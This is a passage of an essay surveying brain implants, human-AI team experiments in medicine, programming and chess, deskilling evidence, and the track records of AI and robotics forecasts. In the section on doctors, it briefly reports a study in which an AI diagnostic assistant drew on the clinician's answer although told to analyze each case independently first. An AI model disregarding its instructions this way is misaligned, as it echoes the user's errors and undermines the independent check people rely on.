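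On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, which companies use to support an application to sell a device. The implant itself has not been approved and remains experimental, as Silverman (2026) cautions in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. More than 30 people have one. UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven of them had surgery at one London hospital within three months. Neuralink is implanting devices faster, but most information about the results comes from trial registrations and the company's own posts, according to *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* (2026).

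Doctors can implant Synchron's Stentrode without opening the skull. They push the device, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, through a vein in the neck to a large vein beside the part of the brain that controls movement. A wire connects it to a unit below the collarbone, as *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* describes. The vein wall limits the signals the electrodes can pick up, so users mainly point and click.

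虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that Synchron paused enrollment for its second-generation Stentrode in November because of a fault in the device's internal wire. The company said it had found no safety problem and the FDA had not ordered the pause. Ten people received the first version, and one of them has used it for more than five years.

Paradromics (2026), a company in Texas, implanted its device in its first long-term user in June. By September she was choosing her own words and had talked to her grandchildren by phone. The announcement quotes two of her messages that came out perfectly, but a couple of chosen examples can't establish an error rate. Academic groups are also continuing to test electrodes that lie on the surface of the brain. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (2026) covers three people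 in a San Francisco trial that began in 2018 and is still at the early-feasibility stage.

| Device | Ability it restores | People or devices | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implants | Hearing | over 1 million devices by 2022 | In routine medical use |
| PRIMA | Central vision | 38 people in the main trial | On sale in Europe, not yet approved in the US |
| Neuralink | Computer control | over 30 people | US pivotal trial approved |
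| Stentrode | Computer control | 10 people with the first version | Enrollment paused for the second version |
| Paradromics Connexus | Speech | first long-term user in June 2026 | Early feasibility study |

The Debrief reported in 2025 that fewer than 100 people worldwide had implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Neuralink alone has since implanted them in more than 20 others, but the total is still very small.

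### How much is known about safety

Companies tend to announce that nobody in a trial suffered a certain kind of harm. For example, Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that none of six participants had a serious brain or blood-vessel problem linked to the device. Across this study and Synchron's earlier Australian one, none of the ten participants had a device-related event that caused death or lasting disability. But if the true risk of such an event were 26%, all ten people would still escape it about one time in 20. The result is encouraging, but it can't rule out a risk that no healthy person would accept.

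*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that the studies are hard to combine. The groups are small and sometimes overlap, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and researchers have examined few devices after removal. Published complications include wound problems, neurological problems around the time of surgery, and changes in the device.

Tu also counts the loss of a function the user has come to depend on. This has already happened with an earlier retinal implant, the Argus II. Its maker, Second Sight, ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting it, which left more than 350 people with aging hardware in their eyes that they could not replace as easily as a phone.

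### Information rates

It is possible to compare these devices with ordinary speech and typing by estimating how much information each carries. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. An average word has about six characters, including the space. So a person who communicates w words a minute sends about

w × 6 × 1 / 60 = w/10 bits per second

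| Method | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse (UC Davis participant) | 6.3 words a minute | 0.6 |
| BCI for imagined handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Typing on a phone | 115 characters a minute | 1.9 |
| Speech BCI at home (UC Davis) | 56 words a minute | 5.6 |
| Speech BCI in the laboratory (Stanford) | 62 words a minute | 6.2, before errors |
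| Very fast typing on a keyboard | 120 words a minute | 12 |
| Natural speech | 160 words a minute | 16 |

The handwriting and phone speeds come from *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. Many young people type on their phones much faster than the phone speed it gives. The Stanford figure should be lower in practice, since with 23.8% of the words wrong, only about 47 words a minute are correct.

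The UC Davis implant let its user communicate almost nine times as fast as he could with his head mouse, but that is only about a third the speed of normal speech, so it would slow down someone who can speak normally.

For cursor control, Card and colleagues measured 2.9 bits a second. If a screen has 196 equally likely targets, each correct choice carries about 7.6 bits, so that rate is roughly one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. The implant was much faster than an ordinary eye tracker on small targets (2.9 bits a second against 0.8), but slower on larger ones (1.7 against 2.6). In 2024, Neuralink reported that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits a second in a similar task, in which its own engineers got about 10 with a mouse.

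Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that this is close to a general human limit. They estimated how many distinguishable choices people make per second in tasks such as typing, speaking and playing video games, and most of the estimates were near 10 bits a second. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the brain discards almost all of it. They concluded that a brain implant would not let people exceed 10 bits a second, and that its user could communicate just as well by telephone.

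The estimate depends on what counts as a choice. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025), in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, object that it leaves out the rapid control of muscles that keeps a person upright or guides a hand. A pianist playing a memorized piece makes few decisions about which note comes next, but many small adjustments to force and timing. Muscles may also be the real limit, in which case an implant that bypassed them would be faster. Zheng and Meister respond with tasks that require little hand movement, such as memorizing a shuffled deck of cards, at which champions reach only about 5 to 18 bits a second.

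The objection about muscles matters less for using AI, because BCIs for speech and cursors carry deliberate choices, which are what Zheng and Meister measured. Even if the true limit were 30 bits a second, today's best speech implant would be far below it.

### Bostrom's objection and the developers' replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the main argument against implants for healthy people in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Surgery carries risks of infection, bleeding and electrodes that shift, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits from a device outside the body. The eye already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a part of the brain that interprets them very well. Sending more data would not help much unless the brain could also understand it faster. Bostrom added that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so an implant can't simply load a concept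 from a computer or another person.

The trials so far support Bostrom. The implants are useful specifically to people who can't use their hands or voices, and the BCIs described here for speech and cursor control only read signals from the brain. Arbaugh's implant moves a cursor, although Vance, in *The Merge*, describes him as someone who would have AI "fused right into his brain". If he asks a chatbot a question, he reads the answer with his eyes, as anyone else would.

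Musk usually replies that output is the bottleneck, because people take in a great deal through their eyes but respond by typing on a phone with two thumbs. He is right that typing on a phone is slow, but people can talk instead, which is already almost three times as fast as the speech implant at UC Davis.

Researchers at Paradromics have found distinct patterns of brain activity for speech that a person attempts and speech that a person only imagines. The company's chief executive, Matt Angle, calls its implant a "conduit between human intention and AI" and expects BCI users to query and control AI models more effectively. A healthy person might want to instruct an AI silently during a meeting, even if it were slower than speaking, but a cheaper device could do much of that. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported a wristband that reads the electrical activity of muscles and lets people write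 at about 21 words a minute by making handwriting movements. It requires no surgery, and users can take it off.

The best precedent for Brooks's view is laser eye surgery, which he mentioned in 2000. He worried that he was missing out by wearing heavy glasses while everybody else went to the mall to have their eyes corrected. Millions of people have chosen surgery over an external device that already worked, so Bostrom's argument can't be a general rule about what people want. But laser surgery takes minutes, leaves no hardware behind, and gives normal vision at most. Brain implants would have to become far safer before healthy people saw them the same way.

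### Trials of enhancement in healthy people

The best-tested methods of enhancing healthy people in controlled experiments don't involve implants. One of the clearest physical gains comes from motorized boots. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, found that people walked 9% faster in the boots than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy to cover the same distance. The increase in speed is about the difference between a normal walk and a slightly hurried one.

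Extra limbs are at an earlier stage. Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) tested a motorized extra thumb, controlled with the toes, on 596 members of the public. About 98% could move objects with it within a minute. The study did not test whether people did useful work faster with the thumb than with two ordinary hands.

Drugs have small effects on thinking. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined placebo-controlled trials. Methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, by 0.12. On an IQ-like scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those would be about 3 and 2 points.

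Gains on simple tests may not carry over to complicated work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo before a task of packing the most valuable combination of items into a limited space. People spent more time and made more moves on the drugs than on the placebo, but their results were slightly worse.

Electrical stimulation through the scalp has been even less reliable. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no evidence of an effect on cognition. Later experiments with repeated sessions have been more promising, particularly in older adults, but offsetting age-related decline is closer to restoration than to the enhancement Brooks had in mind.

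The closest thing to a cognitive implant is an experimental memory device. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) recorded patterns from the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, then stimulated it with the patterns associated with successful recall. Performance on memory tests improved by about a third. The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many such patients have impaired memory. The result makes a memory implant more plausible, but a method that helps an impaired hippocampus may do less for a healthy one.

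The measured enhancements in healthy people are modest and come from boots and pills. AI tools used through an ordinary screen are separate from these enhancements, and far more people have them.

### Surgical trials and AI development

Neuralink received permission for its pivotal trial 34 months after its first implant. If METR's time horizon for AI agents had followed its recent trend throughout that period, it would have doubled eight times, growing about 256-fold. Implants and software benchmarks have no common unit, but the comparison shows how much AI agents could improve during one step of a medical trial.

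The number of electrodes in implants has grown much more slowly than that. BrainGate's first array had 96 in 2004 and Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 in 2024, so the number doubled roughly every six years. More electrodes don't necessarily mean better performance, since the UC Davis speech system needs only 256.

The evidence on software is more favorable to Brooks. The UC Davis participant kept the same electrodes throughout, while researchers repeatedly replaced the programs that interpret their signals. A new decoder halved the time he spent calibrating his cursor each day. The word error rate on prompted sentences fell from 23.8% in the Stanford report to 0.8% in the UC Davis report, although the comparison is rough because the participants and electrode positions differed. Better AI therefore improves implants already in people's heads. But it can't extract information that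 the electrodes never picked up, and average speed barely changed between the two reports.

Proving that an implant is safe enough for healthy people is likely to take longest. If 3,000 people receive a device and none suffers a particular complication, researchers can be about 95% confident that the risk is below one in 1,000. Reaching 3,000 people at 200 implants a year would take 15 years, plus time to observe the devices as they age. In The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients* (2026), the head of a rival company interprets "high-volume" production as hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands. Production in the low thousands would shorten the wait to a few years, but only after sales to patients had grown enormously.

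AI could speed up electrode design and trial analysis, but patients would still have to be followed in real time. If AI progress slowed for two or three decades, healthy people might have time to adopt implants as AI advanced, much as Brooks expected. If progress continues at anything like the current pace, AI will reach human level while brain implants are still a treatment for severe disability.

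### Brooks's exam prediction

In 2000 Brooks thought exams might ban neural implants "fairly soon". Twenty-five years later, the people with BCIs are adults with severe paralysis, whose implants let them write and control a cursor more slowly than other candidates can by hand. An exam board would be more likely to permit such a device as a disability accommodation than to ban it.

Brooks did foresee the problem, but he was wrong about where the technology would be. Examiners already ban phones and smartwatches. In June 2025, several Chinese AI companies turned off photo recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exam to stop students from photographing the questions to get answers. In the next step Brooks described, students could hardly pass an exam without an implant. That would require the implant to do something that a phone on the desk could not.

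## Experiments on people working with AI

Brooks based claim 5, that people stay a step ahead of the machines, on technology inside the body, but people might also stay ahead by using AI through an ordinary screen. To support the claim, they would have to do better with the AI than the AI does alone, not just better than they did without it.

### Symbiosis, augmentation and the extended mind

The American psychologist Licklider (1960) gave an early account of a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He had recorded his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do that work while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the results.

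Licklider thought machines might well outdo the human brain at most things eventually, after a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. A forecast by an Air Force study group implied that this partnership would be useful for about 15 years, but he allowed that it might be 10 or 500.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory later invented the computer mouse, was more interested in how people would change. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person's tools, language, working methods and training as one system that had to develop together. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a brick to a pencil and tried writing with it. If every pencil were that heavy, people would write less and organize their work differently.

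In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto looks up the address of a museum, the notebook does the job that memory does for other people. Clark and Chalmers therefore count its contents among his beliefs, partly because he always has the notebook with him and trusts it without checking.

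The main objection, from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is that depending on something doesn't make it part of your thinking. A diver depends on an air tank, but the tank isn't part of the diver's lungs.

Claim 5 doesn't depend on who is right about this, because even if a person and a chatbot form a single mind, that mind could do worse than the chatbot alone. The condition about trust matters more, because someone who accepts an AI's answers as automatically as Otto accepts his notes will not catch its mistakes.

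### Pairs against the better member alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. On a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those differences are about 10 points and 3 or 4 points.

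The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons where pairs could be measured against the better of the person or the AI working alone, the pairs did worse by 0.35 standard deviations.

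So fewer than one comparison in ten could test claim 5, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. In the analysis, the three researchers also checked only 30 papers at each step of the agents' work and included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the models they cover. Newer models are stronger, and in the earlier analysis pairs did worse mainly when the AI was the stronger partner, so pairs might well do worse in up-to-date studies.

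Results vary widely by task. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an ordering algorithm and a language model produced a restocking recommendation, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two pairings, the person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human forecaster's predictions of how well new ventures would do with the best model's predictions did not beat the model alone. That study only merged finished forecasts, so it doesn't show how the forecasters would have done if they had worked with the model.

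### When a pair can beat both members

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the answer depends on how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes and how well their confidence shows which of them is right. Suppose each gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the person has the final say.

| Questions they get wrong | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Pair's score if the person guesses who is right | Pair's score if the person always knows |
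|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Independent of each other | 64 | 32 | 4 | 80 | 96 |
| Never the same question | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

If a person and an AI each score 80, the pair could do much better, but only if their mistakes differ and the person can tell when the AI is wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the person has no warning of an error.

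Now let the AI improve while the person stays at 80%. Their errors are independent, and the person settles 75% of the disagreements correctly.

| AI's score alone | Disagreements | Share the person must settle correctly to beat the AI | Pair's score at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | over 50% | 88 |
| 90 | 26 | over 69% | 91.5 |
| 95 | 23 | over 83% | 93 |
| 99 | 21 | over 96% | 95 |

The person at first raises the AI's score by eight points and eventually lowers it by four, without having become any worse at the job. Meanwhile, the pair's score keeps rising. Someone in this position would correctly notice that each new model improved their work, but might never find out that the model would do even better without them.

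In an experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone on one task and worse on another. The AI was 73% accurate at both identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% on their own and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's score alone. If the errors on the reviews were independent, participants settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly and needed to settle 69% correctly to match it.

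This arithmetic applies only to choosing between two finished answers. Guo and colleagues point out that a discussion can also produce an answer that neither side had at the start.

### Doctors with a diagnostic assistant

Medicine has some of the best trials, because researchers can score a diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians with access to it had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance.

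One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the doctor's and listed where they differed. They tested it with 70 clinicians. Average scores were 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the clinician answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. The better design helped, but the AI alone still had the highest average (87% in the paper's results, 90% in its abstract). Its lead over the clinicians who used it was small enough to be chance.

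Everett and colleagues also noticed in the transcripts that the AI's analysis seemed to draw on the clinician's answer, even though they had instructed it to analyze each case independently first. An AI that does this is more likely to repeat the clinician's mistakes and less likely to disagree in ways that might expose them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded what doctors did when they disagreed with the AI. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the gain may have come from thinking again, since no group got a second look without the AI.

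The study's counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87% of the time. If the physicians had always known whether to use their own answer or the AI's, they would have reached 94%. They settled about 64% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but needed to settle about 78% correctly to match its accuracy. The AI was Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers. GPT-5 scored 93% on the larger set of questions from which the study drew its sample. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the physicians would have needed to settle about 84% of disagreements correctly to match it, if its errors were independent of theirs.

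The passages were supposed to help physicians check the AI. When a physician had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, the physician switched to the AI's answer in 2 of the 25 cases where no passage seemed to support it, and in 15 of the 23 cases where one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers looked well supported. The result is still worrying for claim 5, because physicians were worst at catching the mistakes that came with apparent evidence.

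How the AI presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which physicians with AI advice did better overall, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved on working without AI.

### Programmers

Programmers have used AI more intensively than almost anyone, but those in one experiment misjudged how much it helped them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when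 they could use AI.

METR, where Becker and Rush did that work, began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished them 4% faster, but both results are compatible with AI having no effect.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks meant that the trial measured AI mainly on the work where it helps least. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this problem worse.

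Asking people directly avoids that problem but brings back the earlier one. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Respondents also put the value of their work in March 2025 at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI, although Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown in a different group at that time. METR's staff, who knew about the slowdown, reported smaller gains than any other group.

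Records of finished work are a third kind of evidence. Epoch AI examined code changes to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and had AI models estimate how long each would take an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The estimates are rough, and employees of an AI company are not typical programmers. Still, AI very probably speeds up experienced programmers now, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

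None of this tests whether the agents would have done as well alone. OpenAI's records suggest that they often wouldn't have, since its agents still needed people to step in on many of the longer tasks. For now, then, programmers still contribute, increasingly by setting goals and checking results, the tasks Licklider reserved for people.

### Chess

Chess players have already gone through all of Licklider's interim. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1998, Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent each used a computer. Such pairings of a human and a computer became known as centaurs.

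Teams of humans and chess programs, known as centaurs, were stronger than computers alone for a surprisingly long time. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their method of working with the programs. The amateurs were good at deciding which advice to follow when the programs disagreed. In a similar event in 2014, according to Kevin Kelly, centaurs won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42.

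The programs kept improving and the players' judgment didn't keep up. The best programs now have ratings of around 3,600, compared with about 2,850 for the best people. Under the standard rating formula, a player 750 points behind can expect

1 / (1 + 10^(750/400)) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3% of the available points. The comparison is rough because programs mostly play one another. But a grandmaster who overrules a program that strong will nearly always be making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, almost every game is now a draw.

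People working with chess programs added value for well over a decade after a machine first beat the world champion in a match, so Licklider's 15 years was about right. It may be unusually hard for people to keep contributing in chess, since the program has the whole board position and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In other work, a doctor can examine the patient, and a manager may know things that nobody has written down. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that people will remain useful longest where they do something other than check the AI's answers.

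### Do people lose skills?

Checking the AI's work also requires a person who could do the job without it. The most-discussed evidence that this ability fades comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. In pooled trials, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

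Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021. The study looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of them in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

A fall that large would matter to patients, but Zhou lists good reasons for caution. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many were sedated. It didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

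Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which is easier to record than an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
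|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial suggests that a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely for these experienced doctors, but a smaller one, from 28% to about 23%, would still be within its margin of error.

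The two studies also tested slightly different conditions, since the Polish doctors kept using AI on other days while the Norwegians lost it altogether. Perhaps people pay less attention when they are used to having help and expect it back soon, in which case the Polish result would reflect habit more than lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, so the risk that doctors lose skill is plausible but not yet established.

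The evidence on students is stronger, and the effect depends on how they use the AI. In a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Bastani and colleagues found that ordinary access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48%. When the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

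Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a more encouraging result with American undergraduates, who studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Those with access to AI did better on a test they took without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The students who used it as a tutor may have been more motivated, so the way they used the AI may not explain all of that difference.

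Outside experiments, many students seem to choose to get answers from AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined records of online mathematics courses. Over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning from problems that AI can easily solve fell by 26.9% in college and 31.3% in high school, but didn't detectably change in fifth grade. The fall among college students disappeared when someone supervised them, so they probably hadn't just become faster at mathematics. Rismanchian and colleagues conclude that the students also learned less.

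### Decades of practice

Most of these trials lasted between an hour and a few months, while Brooks's scenario covers decades. Engelbart would have expected poor early results, since people had the new tool but still used their old methods, as the owners of the first electric factories did for decades. But a medical team that spends five years learning when to distrust its AI may find that knowledge out of date, because a new model makes different mistakes.

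Short trials could also miss the worst of the deskilling. The Polish doctors had practiced for an average of 28 years before they used AI, and even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. Neither study included anyone who had learned the job with AI from the start. Doctors trained that way will be the norm in a generation, and they may never develop the skill to work without it.

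The board game Go has the best long record of people learning from a stronger AI. Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves barely changed for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016, and players began to try moves that nobody had played before. They made these moves in their own games, so they had learned something from the AI that they could use without it, although they still lose to the programs.

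## Track records of past forecasts and surveys of current ones

For half a century, forecasters have been giving dates for when AI will reach human level, and many of those dates have passed. Professional Go players have had ten years to learn from programs that beat them. Whether people in other jobs will get as long depends on when AI reaches human level more generally.

### Moravec's lizards, mice and monkeys

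Hans Moravec based one of the most detailed forecasts for robots on computing power. The human retina detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second. A good vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's image-processing tissue, so scaling up by weight gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounds up to 100 million in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*.

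He then predicted four generations of robots, each with the computing power of a different animal.

| Generation | Computing power | What the robot could do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20,000 MIPS | Run a program for almost any simple chore, without adapting | 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learn from success and failure | about 2020 |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse a task in simulation before trying it | about 2030 |
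| Human | 100 million MIPS | Reason abstractly | 2040 |

The article dates only the lizard and human generations, so the dates in between are estimates based on equal gaps. Moravec's dates also varied between publications. In *Robots*, he put the lizard generation in 2020 and robots comparable to larger mammals in 2030.

The computing forecast held up very well. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected the price of computers powerful enough for humanlike robots to fall to around $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale for about $2,000 in 2025, does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, the same number as 100 million MIPS, though a graphics card is less flexible than a general-purpose computer.

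Moravec's earliest dates were much worse. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of Apollo could build a powerful enough machine in about ten years. Over the next two decades, his estimate of the power required rose a hundredfold. By the late 1990s, the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling every year, and at that rate a hundredfold underestimate delays the predicted date by less than seven years.

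Robots have advanced more slowly than computers. Vacuum cleaners that map a home reached shops around 2010, as Moravec had expected, but he also expected that generation of robots, which he compared to lizards, to dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still saw significant limits in robots' ability to take out the trash. A robot carrying that graphics card would have 5,000 times the computing power Moravec thought a lizard-level robot needed.

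Moravec had said it would count against him if robots had as much computing power as a whole brain and still lacked some ordinary animal or human skill, because brains might then have an ability that computers lack. Robots currently seem to lack skill at handling objects, but a shortage of training would explain this more simply. The wiki page *Hans Moravec* suggests that he overlooked how much more computing it takes to train a program than to run it. It cites Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a program needing 10^16 operations a second to run would need about 10^33 operations in total to train. A computer just fast enough to run that program would take about three billion years to train it.

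This is a little unfair to Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training and copy the results into many robots. He was right about the method, but he greatly underestimated the computation needed if Cotra's estimate is anywhere near correct. Yudkowsky, on the same wiki page, objects to the whole approach. He argues that nobody concludes an AI must run on about 20 watts because a brain does, so the brain's processing power may be an equally poor guide to what an AI needs.

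Moravec also got the order of abilities wrong, which matters more for Brooks's scenario. He expected abstract reasoning to come last, in robots that already understood rooms, objects and people. Instead, software could prove theorems while robots still had trouble handling towels.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil has been more consistent. He first gave 2029 in a 1999 book, and still gives it as the year when AI will be able to do everything a human can. That looked extreme in 1999, but several forecasters now expect AI to match people at cognitive work even sooner. Taken literally, though, his forecast also requires robots to learn physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing within the next three years.

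His other date, 2045, looks much less likely. The billionfold increase in human intelligence that he expects by then would take about 30 doublings, or one every seven to eight months from now on. The number of electrodes in brain implants has doubled about every six years, and no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent.

### How Brooks scores his own predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, but that most of those involving robots would happen *no earlier than* a certain year. He gave his latest verdicts in July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

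| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a lab, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No lab demonstration yet |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a lab, 2028 in use | Correct, called 18 months early |
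| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, "I hope!") | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

Brooks's forecasts about robots and other hardware have been more accurate than his opponents'. He knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of the jobs in the elderly-care prediction, such as helping someone out of bed. In 2018, people called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In his January 2026 review, Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. Even if sales doubled every year and each humanoid went to a different American home, only about 1% of homes would have one by then.

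But a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right. The 2028 prediction will be correct even if nobody ever builds a robot that can help someone out of bed. Scoring predictions this way can show that Brooks was too pessimistic, but not that he was too optimistic. He now thinks such robots are "much, much further away" than 2028, so he is marking a date he considers far too early as correct.

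He doesn't keep to this meaning. In July he said the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because there had been no lab demonstration. A delay can't falsify a "no earlier than" prediction, so he must also be treating the dates as estimates of when the robots will arrive. Figure's trials came after that review, but they probably wouldn't satisfy him, because in January he had asked for a robot that could cope with clutter and at least one step.

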